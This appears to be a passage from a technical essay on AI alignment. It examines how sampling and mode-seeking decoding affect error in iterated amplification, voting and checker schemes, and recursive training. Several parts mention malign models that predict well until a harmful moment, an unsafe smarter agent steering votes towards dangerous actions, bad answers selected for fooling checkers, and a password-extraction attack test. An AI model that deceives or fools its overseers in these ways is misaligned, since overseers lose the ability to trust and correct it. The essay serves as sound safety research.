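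How much this matters depends on the task. Byrnes accepts that language models are good at imitating what a person knows today, which may be enough to review a change to a program. But Hubinger and colleagues want to predict work that a group of highly capable people could do in, say, five years, and use it to align the next generation of models. Over five years, researchers would develop new concepts and learn to use them, and Byrnes doubts that an imitator can reproduce that kind of learning.

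## How errors spread when imitated answers are combined

When a developer combines many calls to an imitated expert, sampling produces different errors in different calls, so voting can often remove them. Mode-seeking decoding repeats the same error whenever the same question comes up, and voting cannot correct it because the replies are identical.

### Splitting, answering, combining and retraining

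In iterated amplification, a human H combines the replies of several copies of a model X, and X then trains on the combined answers. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, H compares two designs for a transit system by asking copies of X about usefulness, cost and risks. Each round of training makes X a better assistant for the next round.

The ideal version of this process is a tree of people called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". A person answers a question and may ask copies of themselves subquestions, and those copies may do the same, and so on. If X imitated the combined system perfectly in every round, it would approach this tree. Supporters of exact imitation like this endpoint because it consists only of people, whose behaviour they can reason about. Critics reply that large groups of people do things that no sensible individual would choose.

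Both sides assume that each reply in the tree has the same probability as it would if the person gave it. Ancestral sampling from a perfect model meets this assumption. If every call returns the mode instead, the tree represents a nonexistent group of people who always give their most common answer, word for word.

### The 2018 experiment and what came after

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network. They replaced the human with a hand-written algorithm and trained a second model, H′, to copy it from records of its decisions. This took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the algorithm per task, while ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

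Both models generated their output one token at a time, either choosing a token from the vocabulary or copying one from the input. Christiano and colleagues do not report whether the models sampled these tokens or took the most probable ones. Most of the questions had one short correct answer, so the decoding method may have made little difference.

Greedy decoding could have mattered for shortest paths. To find the first step of a route, the algorithm queries X for a suggestion. It then gets a second suggestion, choosing at random between querying X again and taking a random neighbouring point, and keeps whichever is closer to the destination. A greedy H′ would make the same choice every time. If it always queried X again, and X was greedy too, both suggestions would be the same point and the comparison could never find a better route.

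The algorithm also returned a question mark whenever the replies it received were inconsistent or inconclusive. Christiano and colleagues left these answers out when they measured accuracy, because a question mark is easy to predict but doesn't show that the model has mastered the task. "I don't know" was similarly easy to predict in early dialogue systems. If a question mark is the most probable reply, a mode-seeking system sends it to the next level every time, while a sampling system sometimes sends an answer that the next level can check.

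Errors built up only slightly with depth. The combined system was a little less accurate on questions at one level than X was on questions one level simpler, because it needed several correct replies to give one correct answer.

Christiano and Ought, a research organisation that studied how to split up questions, later moved away from pure imitation. In their newer version, the model samples two answers, and a human who can ask the model subquestions picks the better one. Training then rewards the model for answers that humans pick. Other researchers still split questions and combine the answers, but they use existing models for each step instead of retraining.

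### Errors that add up and errors that repeat

Suppose each sampled call fails independently with probability ε, and a single failure ruins the final answer. With N calls, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ

If each call has a 0.1% chance of failing, 1,000 calls have a 63% chance of at least one failure. Repeated retraining can raise the failure rate just as much with fewer calls per round. If each round combines ten calls, and the next model copies the combined system's failure rate, a rate of 0.1% rises to 1% after one round, 9.5% after two and 63% after three.

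With mode-seeking decoding, the model gets a given question wrong either every time or never. Suppose the same subquestion appears 200 times in a tree of calls, and the expert gets it wrong 10% of the time. The table shows how many of the 200 replies are wrong.

| Most probable single reply | Sampling | Mode-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| A correct one | about 20 | 0 |
| A wrong one whose wording never varies | about 20 | 200 |

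The expert is equally reliable in both rows. The wrong reply is the mode in the second row only because the correct replies are worded in many different ways. Whoever combines the replies then sees 200 that agree and may take this as confirmation.

Generic replies do similar damage because they pass no useful information to the next stage. Suppose the code reviewer's task is split among 50 calls, one for each file in a large change. Five files contain a serious flaw, and the replies about each follow the first version of the example, in which the expert warns 60% of the time and "Looks fine." is the mode. Sampling produces three correct warnings on average, with only a 1% chance of producing none. If the expert wrongly objects to 5% of sound files, sampling also produces about two false alarms to check. Mode-seeking returns "Looks fine." for all five flawed files, so the final reviewer receives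 no warning about any of them.

### Reliability amplification

In 2016, Christiano coined the term "reliability amplification" for the problem of building a system that fails much less often than its parts. His proposed solution starts with three agents drawn at random. They discuss the question, each proposes an action, and each then votes for every proposal it approves of. The system picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals. If the agents fail independently with probability ε, two or more of the three fail with probability about 3ε².

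For the tree with 1,000 calls and a failure rate of 0.1%, a three-way majority vote on each call would lower the chance of at least one failure from 63% to about 0.3%, but it would triple the number of calls. The next table shows how often a wrong answer wins a majority vote when there is one right answer and one wrong one.

| Wrong samples | Three votes | Five votes | Eleven votes |
|---|---|---|---|
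| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |

Voting raises the error rate in the last row, where most samples are wrong. Christiano treats questions that nearly every agent gets wrong as a separate problem, which he calls security amplification. The figures also hold only if the samples are independent. If five copies all return the mode, their majority vote is no more accurate than a single copy's answer.

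Long answers are harder to vote on because two good ones seldom match. Christiano imagines 99 good answers and one bad one, with each agent choosing among the 100 at random. If agents with different good answers cannot recognise each other's as good, no procedure can bring the failure rate below 1%. Over a series of decisions, three agents may also begin three different sensible plans. If the group takes one agent's first step and that agent later fails, the others may not know how to continue, so the agents need to agree on a shared plan as well as on an action.

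The scheme also assumes that the agents have similar abilities. An unsafe agent that is much smarter than the others could steer the vote towards an action that the others can't recognize as dangerous. Each vote also reduces capability to some extent, because the agents spend time arguing about proposals instead of working on the question.

Christiano therefore asks whether the gains can outweigh the losses. Suppose a round of voting divides the failure rate by R and lowers capability by Δ, while a round of amplification multiplies the failure rate by R′ and raises capability by Δ′. Alternating the two improves both if

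Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

If amplification raises the failure rate tenfold and a vote lowers it a hundredfold, one vote offsets two rounds of amplification. The combination works if those two rounds add more capability than the vote removes. Christiano considered this plausible but far from certain.

### Voting through a million steps

Voting has since worked on a very long task in which every step had a single correct answer. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. In each call, the model made one move and described the new position for the next call. For each move, the system sampled answers until one had k more votes than any other.

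If each answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers are the same, the chance of getting all s steps right is

[1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

With an error rate of 0.1% and no voting, the chance of a million correct moves is practically zero. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises that chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The researchers used a lead of three, and the system made no errors.

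The votes were close to mode-seeking, since the first answer for each move was sampled at a temperature of zero and the rest at 0.1. This worked because the most probable answer was right for nearly every move. Meyerson and colleagues state that no wrong answer may be more likely than the right one. If one is, a low temperature makes it even harder to outvote.

In a preliminary test, two runs over the same 10,000 moves had no errors in common. But in the full run, a few moves had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. To reduce shared errors, the system discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes if this isn't enough, because sampling again with the same prompt may only repeat the mistake.

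The method suits short steps because two answers count as the same vote only if all their moves match. According to the paper's cost formula, at an error rate of 1% per move, asking for 1,000 moves per call would make the whole task more than ten thousand times as expensive as asking for one. The prompt contained a correct strategy, so the experiment tested whether the model could follow a plan, not whether it could split up an open-ended question as a human would.

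### Checkers that vote on one answer

Voting on whether a single answer is acceptable avoids comparing long answers. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (2026), Watts and Sokol have one model write an answer and n independent copies of a checker judge it. The model writes new answers until at least k checkers approve one.

Let b be the share of bad answers before checking, and let P_bad and P_good be the chances that a bad or a good answer gets at least k approvals. The share of bad answers among those that pass is

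b × P_bad / [b × P_bad + (1 − b) × P_good]

In one test, GPT-4o-mini solved a math problem, a user then insisted on a wrong answer, and the model's final answer was incorrect 62% of the time. Six checkers reduced this to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost of one unchecked answer. In the other test, an older model acting as a customer-service assistant revealed a secret password in 22% of its replies to a particular attack. Checking reduced this to 3.2%.

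Watts and Sokol give the threshold as four approvals out of six. However, their formula and measured approval rates give their predictions of 15.5% and 2.2% for the two tests only if the threshold is three. A threshold of four gives about 3.7% and 0.4%, so the experiments may have used three.

Unlike a majority vote, checking helped on the mathematics problem even though most of the original answers were wrong. Checking works only if checkers approve some good answer more often than any bad one. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this when the number of possible answers is enormous. Adding checkers and raising the threshold also select for the bad answers that fool checkers most often.

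At temperature zero, the system's six identical checkers would all give the same verdict, and its writer would repeat any answer that failed.

### How much error a large tree can bear

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* is an online discussion of the imitator that asks for help when its models of the expert disagree. In it, Christiano raised the problem of error per call. He suggested that if the imitator makes a catastrophe at most 1 + ε times as likely as the human would, ε might have to be as small as 1/N for HCH, where N is the number of calls.

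The probability of a tree of N replies is a product of N probabilities. If each can be too high by a factor of 1 + ε, the tree's probability can be too high by a factor of (1 + ε)ᴺ. For 1,000 replies, that factor is about 21,000 when ε is 1% and about 2.7 when ε is 0.1%.

Such precision would require many requests for human help, since Christiano expected their number to grow at least in proportion to 1/ε. He wondered whether the imitator could avoid this by learning from what the human would have done elsewhere in the tree. Michael Cohen, one of the imitator's designers, doubted that a much larger ε would be safe, and said that the closest bound in the paper still had a constant factor of about 40.

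Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, replied by sketching a way to limit the requests. For simplicity, she assumes that each action is a 0 or a 1, that each model of the human predicts a definite action, and that the imitator outputs the maximum-likelihood prediction instead of sampling. Some of the models may be malign, meaning that they predict well until a wrong prediction would do serious harm. The malign models start with a combined weight of at most ε (a different quantity from Christiano's ε), and the true model starts with a weight of at least δ.

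At each step, let p₀ and p₁ be the starting weights of the models that have made no mistakes so far and now predict 0 and 1. The imitator then follows these rules:

- Output 0 if p₀ > p₁ + ε, or if no remaining model predicts 1.
- Output 1 if p₁ > p₀ + ε, or if no remaining model predicts 0.
- Otherwise, ask the human.

If ε is 0.05, weights of 0.60 and 0.30 produce a 0, while weights of 0.40 and 0.38 produce a request for help. Malign models can't determine the outcome when the lead is larger than their total weight. When the split is close, the human's answer eliminates about half the remaining weight. The total number of requests is therefore roughly on the order of log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

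Kosoy thought that removing the simplifying assumptions would be mostly a technical matter. Christiano agreed that the sketch settled the question for predictable humans, and expected a similar result for humans whose behaviour varies, with an overhead that grows as ε²/δ². Cohen was less sure, since error probabilities of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on approach zero but have an infinite sum. If each model makes a definite prediction, however, errors that approach zero must eventually stop.

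The assumption about maximum-likelihood predictions also hides the difference between decoding rules. A computer can write any text as bits, so the sketch could produce a whole review one bit at a time. Choosing the more likely bit each time reproduces the review of a human who would always write the same one, but if a human's reviews vary, this greedy decoding can produce a review that the human would hardly ever write. An extension to such humans would need to sample the bits instead, or show that greedy decoding does no harm.

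The thread also covers mode-seeking over models of the human. Christiano compared training a neural network to searching for the single most probable model, and thought that efficient systems would probably run one model most of the time. Cohen replied that using only the leading model can be much worse than keeping all of them. A full Bayesian predictor's total error grows only with the logarithm of the inverse of the true model's prior weight, which is about 20 bits for a weight of one in a million. With the same prior weight, a predictor that follows the leading model could make nearly a million mistakes if each new leader makes a mistake as soon as it takes the lead. Cohen considered this worst case implausible for ordinary data. Christiano was less reassured, because capable malign models would make very few mistakes before the one that mattered.

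### The objection to exact mimicry

Christiano had already questioned imitation itself in *Against mimicry*. In the essay's example, a human stacks blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over exactly as the human does. By several natural measures, the robot imitates the human best by knocking the blocks over every time, since the human never takes ten seconds to stack them.

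This result depends on the divergence measure. The reverse KL divergence, from the robot to the human, is 4.3 bits if the robot always fails and infinite if it ever stacks slowly. The forward divergence, from the human to the robot, is always infinite because the robot can never stack quickly. One commenter proposed a measure that counts slow stacking as close to fast stacking. That would solve the problem for blocks, but applying it to text requires a good measure of how close two answers are, as does minimum Bayes risk decoding.

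Christiano later explained that the main concern was imitating an amplified system. Each round of amplification makes the system more capable, so eventually a single model won't be able to copy it exactly. Suppose the system writes detailed reviews 90% of the time and "Looks fine." 10% of the time. A weaker model can copy the two-word reply perfectly but not the detailed reviews. If it learns by text prediction, it spreads the 90% over many different flawed attempts, which leaves "Looks fine." as the most likely single output. Mode-seeking would therefore always return that reply, even though sampling would usually return a flawed attempt at a detailed review.

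The alternative to imitation in *Against mimicry* is to have the system maximise something, such as a person's rating of how well it reproduced the intended behaviour. Christiano calls this sensible but wants to avoid the risks of maximisation. A companion essay, *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, looks for a method between imitation and maximisation, because real systems are likely to be very strong in some respects and weaker than people in others.

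### Training the next model on the most probable answers

When one model's outputs are used to train the next, the effects of the decoding rule become part of the new model. In the second version of the code-review example, the expert warns 25% of the time, so about 2,500 of 10,000 sampled reviews of such changes are warnings. If the training data instead contain only the most probable reviews, they include no warnings. The next model then learns never to warn, and sampling from it cannot bring the warnings back.

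Sampling loses information too, but more slowly. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, prove that if each model learns only from a limited number of samples from the previous model, rare outcomes disappear first, and eventually only one outcome remains. A warning with a probability of one in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from 10,000 samples. If it is absent, a model that learns the sample frequencies exactly will never produce it.

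Their experiment with language models, however, used beam search instead of sampling. They trained a small Meta model, OPT-125m, on encyclopedia articles and generated the next model's training text with a beam width of five. Over several generations, the models increasingly produced text to which the original model assigned high probability, along with some errors that it would never have made. The results therefore reflect both repeated training and a mode-seeking rule. Penalising repetition did not help and roughly doubled the models' perplexity.

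*Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) separates the two effects by comparing decoding rules over ten generations. Greedy decoding and beam search caused the worst collapse. With these methods, quality fell quickly and then levelled off, while with the sampling methods it fell steadily. An ideal learner would show a similar pattern, because one round of training on greedy outputs would remove all variety from its answers and later rounds could not reduce it further.

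Sampling at a temperature of 0.9 also did badly, reducing diversity by 70% in both models tested. This is partly because the sharpening compounds with each round. If each model learned its training data perfectly, ten rounds at 0.9 would have the same effect as a single round at 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A one-word warning that the expert gives 25% of the time would fall to about 4%, even though one round at 0.9 would hardly change it.

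### Whether keeping the original data is enough

The standard reply is that collapse comes from discarding human data. When Shumailov and colleagues mixed 10% of the original text into each round of training, performance declined only slightly. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers can avoid collapse by adding synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing it. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) likewise describes accumulating data as the more robust approach.

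Researchers still disagree about how much human data is needed to prevent model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse is inevitable with purely synthetic data, but that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that small fixed shares are not enough and that the amount needed is larger than earlier work implied. For image-generating diffusion models, *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) cites cases where a little synthetic data did considerable harm and others where it was harmless or useful.

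Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses "collapse" to mean that a model's errors are significantly larger than those of a model trained on the same amount of natural data. By this definition, a model could be stable from one round to the next and still count as collapsed.

*SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the known remedies assume the developer controls the training loop, knows which model generated the data, or has labels for it. Developers of an amplification scheme would usually meet at least one of these conditions, since they generate the data themselves. They could store every human decision and keep training on it.

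But accumulation also fits amplification poorly because the oldest training data can be the worst. In the 2018 experiment, X gave random answers at first and improved over time. Christiano and colleagues used each answer about ten times and then deleted it, but they kept collecting the algorithm's decisions about how to split questions and combine replies. In a real system, such records would preserve how people reason about each step, but not human answers to the hardest questions, because no human could have answered those alone. Every training example for these questions comes from the combined system, so the variety of those examples depends on how that system decoded its replies.
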